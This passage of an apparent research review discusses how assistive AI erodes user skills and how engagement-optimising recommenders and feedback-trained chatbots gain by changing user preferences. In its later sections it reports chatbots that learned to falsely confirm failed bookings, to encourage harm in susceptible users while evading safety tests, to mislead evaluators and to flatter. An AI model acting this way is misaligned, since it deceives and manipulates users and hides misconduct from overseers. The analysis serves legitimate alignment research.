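How fast the user and the decoder learn also matters. In the model's equations, with both penalties at 0.5, each update multiplies a small error in the decoder's setting by 1 − 2α, where α is the decoder's learning rate. A rate of 0.1 reduces the error by a fifth each time. At a rate of 1.2, the decoder overshoots and the error grows by 40 per cent with every update, so the decoder never settles.

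In the experiment, tracking improved significantly over five minutes, even when the decoder started from random settings. People tracked better with a slower-learning decoder than with a faster one. The decoder's initial settings and its effort penalty made no difference to tracking. The penalty result agrees with the model for small penalties, where the model predicts almost perfect tracking regardless of the exact penalty. Madduri and colleagues conclude that their framework predicted the outcome of the interaction and that properties of the interface can shape what users do.

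Good tracking depends on both the user and the decoder, however, and five minutes is too short to show how long the user's new skill lasts. A person who has learned to control one decoder may have to relearn after an update. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under the assumptions of its model, co-adaptation cannot do better than the best fixed decoder if the user learns to control that decoder optimally. An adapting decoder is therefore most useful when the designer cannot find the best fixed one in advance.

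### Taking over from automation

People who supervise an automated system often perform poorly when they suddenly have to take over. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) lists this "out-of-the-loop" problem among the well-documented drawbacks of automation. Schrills and Franke expect AI to increase the underlying risks, including misplaced trust, reduced situational awareness and loss of skill.

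Loss of awareness and loss of skill need different remedies. Suppose a car's steering aid switches off at roadworks. A driver who was reading needs several seconds to find out where the car is and which lanes are closed, so an earlier warning would help. A driver who was watching the road but has not steered through roadworks for two years needs practice, and a few more seconds of warning may make little difference. Experimenters could separate the two problems by comparing takeovers after short and long warnings.

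The two-line model shows why performance records may not reveal the second problem. If a person with a skill of 5 receives 8 units of help in three sessions, performance is a perfect 10 every time, but skill falls to 2.4. If the machine then fails, performance also drops to 2.4. Failures are also likely in unusual conditions, so the person may face the hardest part of the job with the least practice.

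### Unaided performance after AI assistance

Recent trials have tested whether help from AI systems affects mental work similarly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4, and others practised without it. The students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others during practice but 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI.

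The exam result compares students who practised with GPT-4 to classmates who practised alone, so the GPT-4 students may have learned less from the same exercises without forgetting any mathematics they already knew. For a school, this is still a harm, because the exercises are meant to teach. The result applies to unrestricted access, and a tutor that gives hints without answers would leave more of the work to students.

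*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI assistance, but after it was removed they performed significantly worse and were more likely to give up. The paper suggests this happens because AI leads people to expect immediate answers and denies them the experience of working through difficulties.

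People who give up on a problem they might have solved score nothing on it, so test scores can understate their skill. The two-line model leaves this out because its unaided performance depends only on skill. A trial could separate ability from persistence by requiring everyone to spend the same time on each problem. If the difference in scores disappeared, people would mainly have lost persistence, which might recover faster than missing knowledge. Either loss matters for someone who has to finish a task alone.

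*Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that are more and less susceptible to AI use, with and without supervision, and finds that students spent less time studying and learned less. The data come from ordinary use and cover a much longer period than a typical experiment. But the study did not assign students to use AI, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that other changes affected the compared groups equally.

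Not all assistance reduces unaided performance. In the racing study, full assistance left people about as skilled as practice alone did, and assistance that gradually faded left them more skilled, at least in the short term. The study tested steering aids, not language models, so it doesn't contradict the classroom results.

### When losing a skill matters

One objection to these concerns is that losing an unneeded skill does no harm. People who can't navigate by the stars manage well with a map. The objection is strongest when the help will always be available and nobody needs the skill for anything else. A person with a permanent mobility limitation may want a feeding robot to avoid struggling with a fork. A robot that withdrew its help whenever they ate successfully would defeat that purpose. The same withdrawal can be useful in therapy, where the patient wants to move without a robot.

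The objection fails when the person must be able to take over. A driver needs to steer when the aid switches off, and a student needs to calculate in an exam. How much skill is worth preserving depends on how likely the person is to have to take over and how serious a poor performance would be. In the two-line example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the machine will be absent from the second session, and that it otherwise gives all the help the person needs. The best amount of help during practice is then about 4.8 units, almost as much as if the machine were always there. But if a squared shortfall counts ten times as much when the person is working alone as it does during practice, the best amount is again 3. Regular practice can therefore be justified even when the machine rarely fails, if the consequences of failure are severe, as in driving.

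Some people need a skill even if they never do the whole task themselves. An engineer who lets an AI system do a calculation may still have to judge whether the answer is plausible, and a student may need algebra to understand the next course. In these cases, the designer should measure whether people can find the system's errors or learn the next subject, since doing the whole task alone might require more skill than they need.

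A loss of skill can also increase reliance without changing what the person values. In the two-line model, someone with a skill of 5 falls 5 units short without help, but someone whose skill has dropped to 3.5 falls 6.5 units short. Help is worth more to the second person, who has good reason to use it more often. A controller whose objective is to maximise use can therefore score higher on that objective when the person loses skill.

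## Why a controller can gain by changing what users want

A controller that maximises use can also gain by changing what a person wants. Suppose a video service counts clicks, and one user enjoys cooking, chess and politics equally. The service picks the right topic 60 per cent of the time, so 100 suggestions bring 60 clicks. If the user cared only about politics, the service would be right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that showing 20 political videos in a row would make the user care only about politics, but bring just 6 clicks. The other 80 suggestions would then bring 72 clicks, for a total of 78, so the service would gain 18 clicks by narrowing the user's interests.

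### The argument and its premises

The general argument has five premises:

1. The user's responses determine the system's score.
2. The user's preferences affect those responses.
3. The system's actions affect the user's preferences.
4. Some of the preferences the system can produce lead to a higher score, even after the cost of producing them.
5. The optimiser, whether it plans or learns by trial and error, can find the actions that produce them.

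If all five are true, a good enough optimiser will settle on a policy that changes what the user wants, even if nobody intends it. The argument also applies to a system whose designers care only about the user, as long as they measure success by the user's own evaluations.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give an early version of this argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They consider a recommender system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing the users whose clicks it has to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learning program behaves as if it did not exist, and warn that changing the algorithm or the training procedure can make the program start acting on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*,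 list four works on such incentives from 2020 to 2022, including their own.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Evans and Kasirzadeh, used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns the long-run value of each action. As Sparr (2022) recounts in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, the program learned to tamper with users' preferences when people in its environment became more polarised after seeing opposing views. This supports the premise that an optimiser can find a change in users' preferences that benefits it. However, the researchers built the effect of recommendations on preferences into the environment.

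Designers decide whether the user's responses determine the score. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, designers of recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually equate the reward with engagement, such as clicks. By contrast, the objective of Emken and colleagues' treadmill robot contained only step height and the robot's own force, so making a walker enjoy the treadmill would have done little to improve its score.

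Users' preferences affect their responses, but sometimes only weakly, because people also click from habit or because an item is at the top of a list. The weaker the effect, the less a system gains from a change in preferences.

Whether a system's actions change people's preferences is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a taste in music and a religious belief. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to influence people to express preferences that fit the model a learning algorithm assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) The paper's formal set-up separates the true reward function from the model of how people state preferences, so success would show that a design can change people's answers, but not necessarily their values.

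A change in a user's preferences can raise or lower the controller's score, and which it does has to be measured. A user who develops a taste for long walks, for example, may watch fewer videos. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests that people with predictable preferences may be easier to serve, which is one reason to expect that some changes would raise the score.

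Finally, the optimiser has to be able to find such a change. A controller with a handwritten user model can plan only the changes that the model includes. Fang and colleagues' feeding robot, for example, cannot plan to change how involved the user wants to be. A system that learns from logs is not limited in this way, because if preferences shift after certain recommendations, the shift affects later clicks, and a program trained to predict those clicks can learn the pattern without an explicit variable for preferences.

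### Decision processes with changing preferences

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is

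M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S contains the states of the world outside the person, and A contains the system's actions. Each θ in Θ is an evaluative state, which determines how the user judges what happens. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next outside state and the next evaluative state. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a user in evaluative state θ gives to one step. A user can also judge steps that would happen after their evaluative state had changed. For example, someone who dislikes gambling can judge today a system that would keep them gambling happily next year.

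Carroll and colleagues call the evaluative state a cognitive state, and they include in it beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's judgements, as well as preferences. They define a reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person at that time. A user who has just eaten may therefore appear to have a new reward function for food. Carroll and colleagues think that hunger and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in reward, but existing methods can't reliably distinguish them from changes in preference. A change in θ is therefore weaker evidence of a preference shift than the notation suggests.

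To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the user's development with a no-action baseline. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of evaluative states the user passes through, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the user if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user in this sense. If even one of the best policies leaves the user's development as it would have been, there is no influence incentive. Users can also change without being influenced, so preventing a change can itself be influence. For example, a system influences a user if it keeps them interested in football when they would otherwise have lost interest.

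The objective in the basic argument is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Over the horizon H, the user's evaluative state at each step, θ_t, determines that step's score. This seems fair, since the person living through a moment gets to judge it. A recommender system that adds up clicks scores outcomes in much the same way, even if its designers never considered other ways to score them.

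A designer might instead add θ to the ordinary state, as the desk-delivery robot does with workload, and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this doesn't settle whose judgement counts. If that function scores each step by the current θ, the objective is still real-time reward.

### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state or leaves him in it. An appendix to the paper gives values for an example with the same mathematical structure:

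| Who judges the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The first influencing action scores −100 because the original Bob judges it. Every later one scores 100 because by then Bob has changed.

| Horizon | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
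| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Mixing the two actions never does better than the higher total in each row. Influence therefore pays from the third step, and from that horizon on, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive. (Two summary tables in the paper's appendices imply a shorter horizon, but the values above and the main text both give three steps.)

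The original Bob would rate three steps of conspiracy content at −300 in total, and the converted Bob would rate them at 300. The calculation uses the original Bob's opinion only once. The appendix uses the same numbers for a fitness program that nudges a tired user named Diana, who is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. The influence incentive is equally strong in both cases, so its strength is no guide to which changes are acceptable.

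A system can gain by influencing a user who opposes the influence both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a user first values doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. After the change, the values are 25 and 20, so the user still prefers that the system do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing each time gives a total of 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because the changed user scores both actions higher.

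Real-time reward in this example depends heavily on treating scores from different evaluative states as if they were on one scale. A defender could argue that the original Bob's −100 is too small a penalty. If he truly objects to years as a conspiracy theorist, the penalty he gives the first influencing action should grow with the horizon until influence no longer increases the total reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores until influence increases the total again, and the two would keep adjusting their scores without end. Whether the scores are comparable matters a great deal for whether the system benefits Bob, but less for whether the incentive to influence him exists, because a service that counts clicks adds them up regardless of which Bob made them.

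### When a long enough horizon is sufficient

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for finite processes with two evaluative states and no randomness. The user starts in θ_0 and moves to θ_1 only if the system takes a particular influencing action, in a state it can reach. The change is permanent. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future:

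r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · U_RT over the first h steps, as h → ∞

where the system follows policy π from outside state s and evaluative state θ. Let s_0 be the initial state and s′ the state immediately after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_1) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_0) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never changes the user. The real-time objective then creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed user than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon makes changing the user the best choice.

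The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influencing action and then follows π. The reward it loses on the way is fixed, so the effect on its average reward shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Its total reward eventually exceeds that of any policy that leaves the user unchanged by more than ε times the number of steps. A finite process has only finitely many such policies, so a single horizon is long enough for this to hold against all of them.

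In Bob's example, the required horizon depends on the initial loss from influencing him and the later gain. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. Before conversion, he still scores doing nothing at 10 and the first influencing action at −100. Only his score for conspiracy content after conversion varies.

| Converted Bob's score per step | Shortest horizon at which influence pays |
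|---|---|
| 100 | 3 steps |
| 20 | 13 steps |
| 11 | 112 steps |
| 9 | Never |

With one step a day, even a one-point advantage per step would make up for the initial loss in less than four months. The theorem's condition states precisely the premise that some preferences lead to higher scores, but the proof gives no reason to think that real users meet it. Real users also change gradually, sometimes change back, and may leave a service that annoys them. If Bob closed his account after the first conspiracy video, the controller would have no later steps in which to make up for the loss.

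### Shortening the horizon

Since the incentive depends on later steps, an obvious remedy is to make the system myopic. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system in the example would not change the original Bob. Krueger and colleagues favour myopia for this reason, but other researchers have found that influencing users can benefit a system within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

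A shorter horizon reduces the system's incentive to influence users in two ways. If a kind of influence takes at least ten steps, a system that optimises over five cannot discover it in training. A short horizon can also end before influence becomes worthwhile. Bob can change in one step, but the system needs three steps to make up what it loses by changing him. However, a longer horizon can also include the later harm from influence, which reduces the incentive for harmful influence.

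Carroll and colleagues' example of this last effect is clickbait, which attracts more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. In an illustration with invented numbers, the system earns a reward of 5 for showing a trusting user ordinary news and 8 for showing clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the user stops trusting the service, and anything it shows earns 2. A myopic system chooses clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while showing only news would earn 50.

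A two-step controller avoids this. Clickbait followed by anything else earns 10, while news followed by clickbait earns 13, so the controller starts with news. Every plan ends with clickbait, but if the controller replans after each step, as in MPC, it never carries out the last step of a plan and shows news every time. A system that followed its whole plan for a session of fixed length would show clickbait at the end.

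Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but add that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait might let a system discover ways to encourage addiction. A short horizon also doesn't help a user who has already changed. Once Bob has been converted, showing him another conspiracy video scores 100 and stopping scores −100, so even a one-step system would keep him as he is.

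The incentive to influence users also doesn't always grow or shrink steadily with the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. The system must stick with its first choice. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested just 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

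A system's horizon may also be longer than it appears. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender system that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The system seems myopic because it chooses one video at a time, but the watch time used to train its predictor also depends on the videos it showed later in the session. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on new sessions, the system's choices change, and so does the next set of records. This cycle is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating the long-run value of actions and choosing the best ones. With accurate enough estimates, it leads to the policy that maximises watch time over the session.

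Carroll and colleagues point out that accurate estimates are hard to obtain, that users and videos change, and that real services filter and reorder the results. These complications may weaken the effect, but a designer who wants a myopic system still has to check both how many steps it plans and what period its metric covers.

### Removing the incentive through causal structure

Farquhar and colleagues keep the horizon the same and change which effects of an action count towards the score. Their method protects what they call delicate parts of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Ranking such beliefs might be unethical, and even where a ranking is possible, designers might get it wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the system to have nothing to gain from steering these beliefs in any direction.

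They represent the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's actions and its score. For a recommender system, a simple version has two paths:

- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → user's preferences → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences if it could gain by choosing its effect on them independently of its other effects, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains. This incentive can exist only if the causal diagram has a path from the system's action through the user's preferences to its score.

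A path-specific objective removes that path from the calculation, although it remains in the world. To score a possible action, the system

1. predicts how the user's preferences would develop after a default action, such as doing nothing
2. predicts everything else as it would follow from the action under consideration
3. calculates the score as if the user had the preferences from the first prediction.

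The score is U(a, Z_ā), where a is the action being considered, ā is the default action, and Z_ā represents the preferences the user would have after the default.

This works for Bob if the default is to do nothing, because the Bob in the calculation then never changes. Three steps of conspiracy content score −300 instead of 100, while doing nothing scores 30. The controller gains nothing by influencing him, however many steps ahead it plans.

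The same method fails in the clickbait example. Suppose the user's trust is the delicate variable and ordinary news is the default. The user in the calculation always trusts the service, so clickbait scores 8 at every step and news scores 5. Over ten steps, the predicted total is 80 for clickbait and 50 for news, so the system chooses clickbait every time. The real user loses trust after the first step, and the actual total is 26. A longer horizon no longer helps, because the calculation leaves out the loss of trust that had made clickbait the worse choice. Carroll and colleagues find that clickbait is also the best policy under a similar objective, which scores each step by the preferences the user would have had without the system.

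The system in this example destroys the user's trust even though it has no instrumental control incentive over trust, since a change in trust does not affect its score. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the objective still creates an influence incentive, because every best policy changes the user relative to the baseline. This definition matters more to someone who has lost trust in their news service, because it includes changes that successful optimisation causes as a side effect, while the narrower causal definition includes only changes that benefit the system.

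Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects remain. Their method's safety depends on a condition they call stability, which means that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A single example of ordinary behaviour causing harm shows that a system is not stable, but how to prove stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues take Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender system as evidence that many real settings are not stable.

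The calculation also requires a prediction of what the user would have wanted after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects, except for those within one time step. The objective combines parts of two histories, one with the recommendations and one without, and nobody can observe the same person in both. The designer therefore has to rely on a user model, and errors in that model affect the score. Choosing the default can also be difficult. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the no-action option in their clickbait example and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

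Cutting the path in the world would avoid these predictions, but a LessWrong post on incentives to manipulate beliefs doubts that this is possible. It argues that people cannot give useful feedback on a system if nothing it produces can affect their beliefs. For example, people have to read a recommended news article to judge it, and reading it may change what they think.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and describes influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad. It agrees with Carroll and colleagues that designers must decide which of a user's changing preferences should count, but objects that their framework lacks a layered account of human values. It aims to govern influence responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality. This is a strong objection to the goal of eliminating influence, since a tutor or therapy program that changed nothing about its users would be of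 little use. The objection does not weaken the five premises, because even if some influence is unavoidable, the controller's objective still affects its direction. The video service in the first example would still gain by steering its user away from cooking and chess.

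## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

The available studies of whether real services steer people, as the video service in the example does, bear on three different claims: that a system has an incentive to change users, that training has taught it a strategy for exploiting their responses, and that users' preferences have changed and stay changed after the system stops acting on them. A system can have the incentive without ever learning the strategy, and it can learn to exploit people's existing weaknesses without changing what they want.

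| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | An incentive or effect follows from stated assumptions | Whether people behave as assumed |
| Training with simulated users | A learning program finds a strategy | Whether the strategy works on people |
| Experiment with real users | A system changes people, and by how much | What happens over longer periods |
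| Incident in a deployed service | A problem gets past a company's own checks | How much users changed, as there is no comparison group |

The evidence is listed from least to most like ordinary use, but an incident is weaker proof than an experiment of what caused a change in users.

### Planning the opinions of a social network

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, applied MPC to a recommender system whose users also influence each other. Their user model extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread:

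x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + Λ·x(0)

Here x lists the users' opinions on one topic, from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. The action u is the recommended item's position on the same scale, and every user receives the same item. A describes how users influence each other, B describes how strongly the item influences each user, and Λ contains each user's stubbornness, which is how firmly they hold on to their initial opinion. A user with a stubbornness of 1 never changes their opinion.

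The team assumed that people engage most with items close to their own opinion. The controller therefore minimises, over time, the sum of the squared distances between the users' opinions and the item:

θ = Σ (x_i − u)²

The model-free controller minimises θ for the present step only, by recommending the average of the users' current opinions. It needs no user model. The MPC controller is given every opinion and all three matrices exactly. It calculates the steady state with the lowest θ and plans a 50-step route to it.

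An invented example with two users shows what planning adds. One user is completely stubborn, with an opinion fixed at 0. The other starts at 0.8, and each new opinion is 0.5 times the present one, plus 0.4 times the item's position, plus 0.1 times the initial opinion. Without a recommender, this user would stay at 0.8. The model-free controller starts with an item at 0.4, halfway between the two users. As the second user's opinion falls, the items move down with the average, until they settle at 0.13 and the user at 0.27. The best steady state for a planner has items at 0.03 and the user at 0.18, which lowers θ from 0.036 to 0.025. The planner gains by bringing the persuadable user closer to the stubborn one, so that one item suits both better.

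Sprenger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of random networks with 20 users each. MPC scored better than the model-free controller every time, but only slightly. Relative to the same network without a recommender, both shifted opinions by similar amounts. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average shift was 0.5 per cent, and the largest was 92.5 per cent with MPC and 91.6 per cent with the model-free controller. The largest figures may overstate how far anyone moved, because they are percentages of the opinion a user would otherwise have reached. A move from 0.04 to 0.077 would count as 92.5 per cent.

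The methods differed much more in a network built around one radical user. This user's opinion was fixed at 0 and had no direct influence on the other five users, who started between 0.59 and 0.83 and were easy to persuade. MPC achieved a steady-state cost 57 per cent lower than the model-free controller's and shifted opinions 24.9 per cent more on average. The radical's opinion could affect the others only through the recommender, which could not move the radical and so moved the others towards 0.

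Sprenger and colleagues demonstrate an influence incentive in a model that assumes both confirmation bias and persuadable users. A myopic controller, which does not look ahead, can move opinions almost as far as one that plans. With either controller, final opinions stay within the range of the initial ones, so an extreme view can spread only if it falls within that range at the start. Sprenger and colleagues think the planner's advantage is probably unachievable in practice, because no service could know a real network's dynamics exactly.

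### Recommending people to one another

A later paper, *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024), models a recommender that decides whose opinions each user encounters. Every user has opinions on several items. The system connects users whose opinions are similar enough, and each user then adopts the average of their own and their connections' opinions. This changes which users are similar, so the system redraws the connections and the cycle repeats.

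The team proved that users end up either in agreement or in separate groups. In a simulation with 14 users and three businesses, the initial opinions came from ratings on the review site Yelp. When the system connected only users whose opinions were within a distance of 0.1, nobody was connected to a user with a different opinion, so no opinions changed. At 0.4 the users formed several groups, and at 0.9 they all agreed. For opinions on a single item, a limit of 0.4 allows at most three groups, because a scale from 0 to 1 has no room for a fourth group more than 0.4 away from the others.

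The separation depends on the cut-off, because once two groups are further apart than the limit, their members never meet again. Users in the model also have no friends outside the system and no attachment to their initial opinions. If they had even a little regular contact across the cut-off, averaging would slowly bring the groups together. Only the starting ratings are real, so the simulation does not test whether people adopt the average of what they see.

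This recommender follows a fixed rule and has no engagement objective, so the opinion changes it causes are evidence of a possible side effect, not of an incentive or a learned strategy. Chen and colleagues study deliberate steering separately, by adding outside accounts that use receding-horizon control to try to move everyone to a chosen opinion.

Learning algorithms can have similar side effects. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats preferences as fixed, while its modelled users are again assumed to drift towards whatever it recommends. The more it repeats what has worked and the less it experiments, the more it can polarise them. Lankireddy and colleagues compare this result with a 2014 study of film recommendations by Nguyen and colleagues, in which users received a narrower selection over time and those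 who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. That study found a change in what people saw, but the same people might have chosen just as widely from a complete catalogue.

### Experiments on real feeds

A feed experiment can measure both sides of this distinction by changing the ranking of posts and then asking people about their attitudes. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Some users kept the usual algorithmic feed, while others saw the newest posts first. Over three months, the chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms and showed them more political content and more untrustworthy content. It did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

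During the same election, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) reduced what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures. These null results count against the idea that a few months of different ranking will noticeably change most people's politics. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the years of algorithmic ranking participants had already experienced.

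Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing more or fewer posts hostile to political opponents changed people's feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The extension selected posts by their hostility, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

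*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, describes a seven-week experiment conducted in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, but people who switched the other way did not move back. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An algorithm can therefore keep affecting what people see after they stop using it.

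The experiments on X show that ranking can change attitudes, but not that the ranking algorithm learned to change them because doing so helped it meet its training objective. A change of attitude also isn't always a preference shift, since someone may judge a politician differently after learning a new fact while still wanting the same things from government. To separate the two, researchers could give users who saw different rankings the same information and the same unranked set of posts at the end, then compare what they choose.

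### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

For chatbots, the incentive comes from training on users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from this training. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation, and the team converted the ratings into thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

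The team built four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn approval:

- In therapy-like talks, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
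- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In a further test of the therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. A chatbot that misbehaved with all such users and no one else would do so in only one conversation in 50, so an average over all users would hardly reveal it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the trained model's harmful behaviour.

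Two remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. When another language model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues gives clear evidence that the chatbot learned a strategy targeted at susceptible users. It doesn't show that the chatbot shifted users' preferences, because the team made these users susceptible in advance and the chatbot only found the weakness. The descriptions of these users often implied that they were gullible, which might have made them unusually easy to recognise, but Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged without that hint. They also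 call their set-up for advice about harmful actions unrealistic.

The chatbot learned all this while optimising over only one or two exchanges. Horizons of up to ten exchanges made training unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, so the experiment does not test whether planning further ahead makes manipulation worse. But it shows that a short horizon does not protect users when they already reward bad advice.

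Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on people, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They cite concurrent research by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

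### Agreeable chatbots and people's judgement

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done.

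After eight exchanges, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

The effect on judgement is large for a single conversation, but part of it may come from criticism rather than praise, because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies for approval. They also measured judgements and intentions immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether people still felt justified a month later or actually failed to apologise.

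In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal problems with their chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives, and a second processing step removed any validating language from its replies.

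| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

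The smaller preference for human advice may not be a preference shift, because the two groups were asked about different chatbots and people may have liked the agreeable one better. To show a shift, the study would have had to ask everyone about the same chatbot. The drop in social satisfaction is stronger evidence of a shift, because random assignment should have made the groups' friends and families similar. But the difference is small, and the study did not test whether it lasted after people stopped using the chatbot. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so these weekly outcomes can't be compared with a no-action baseline.

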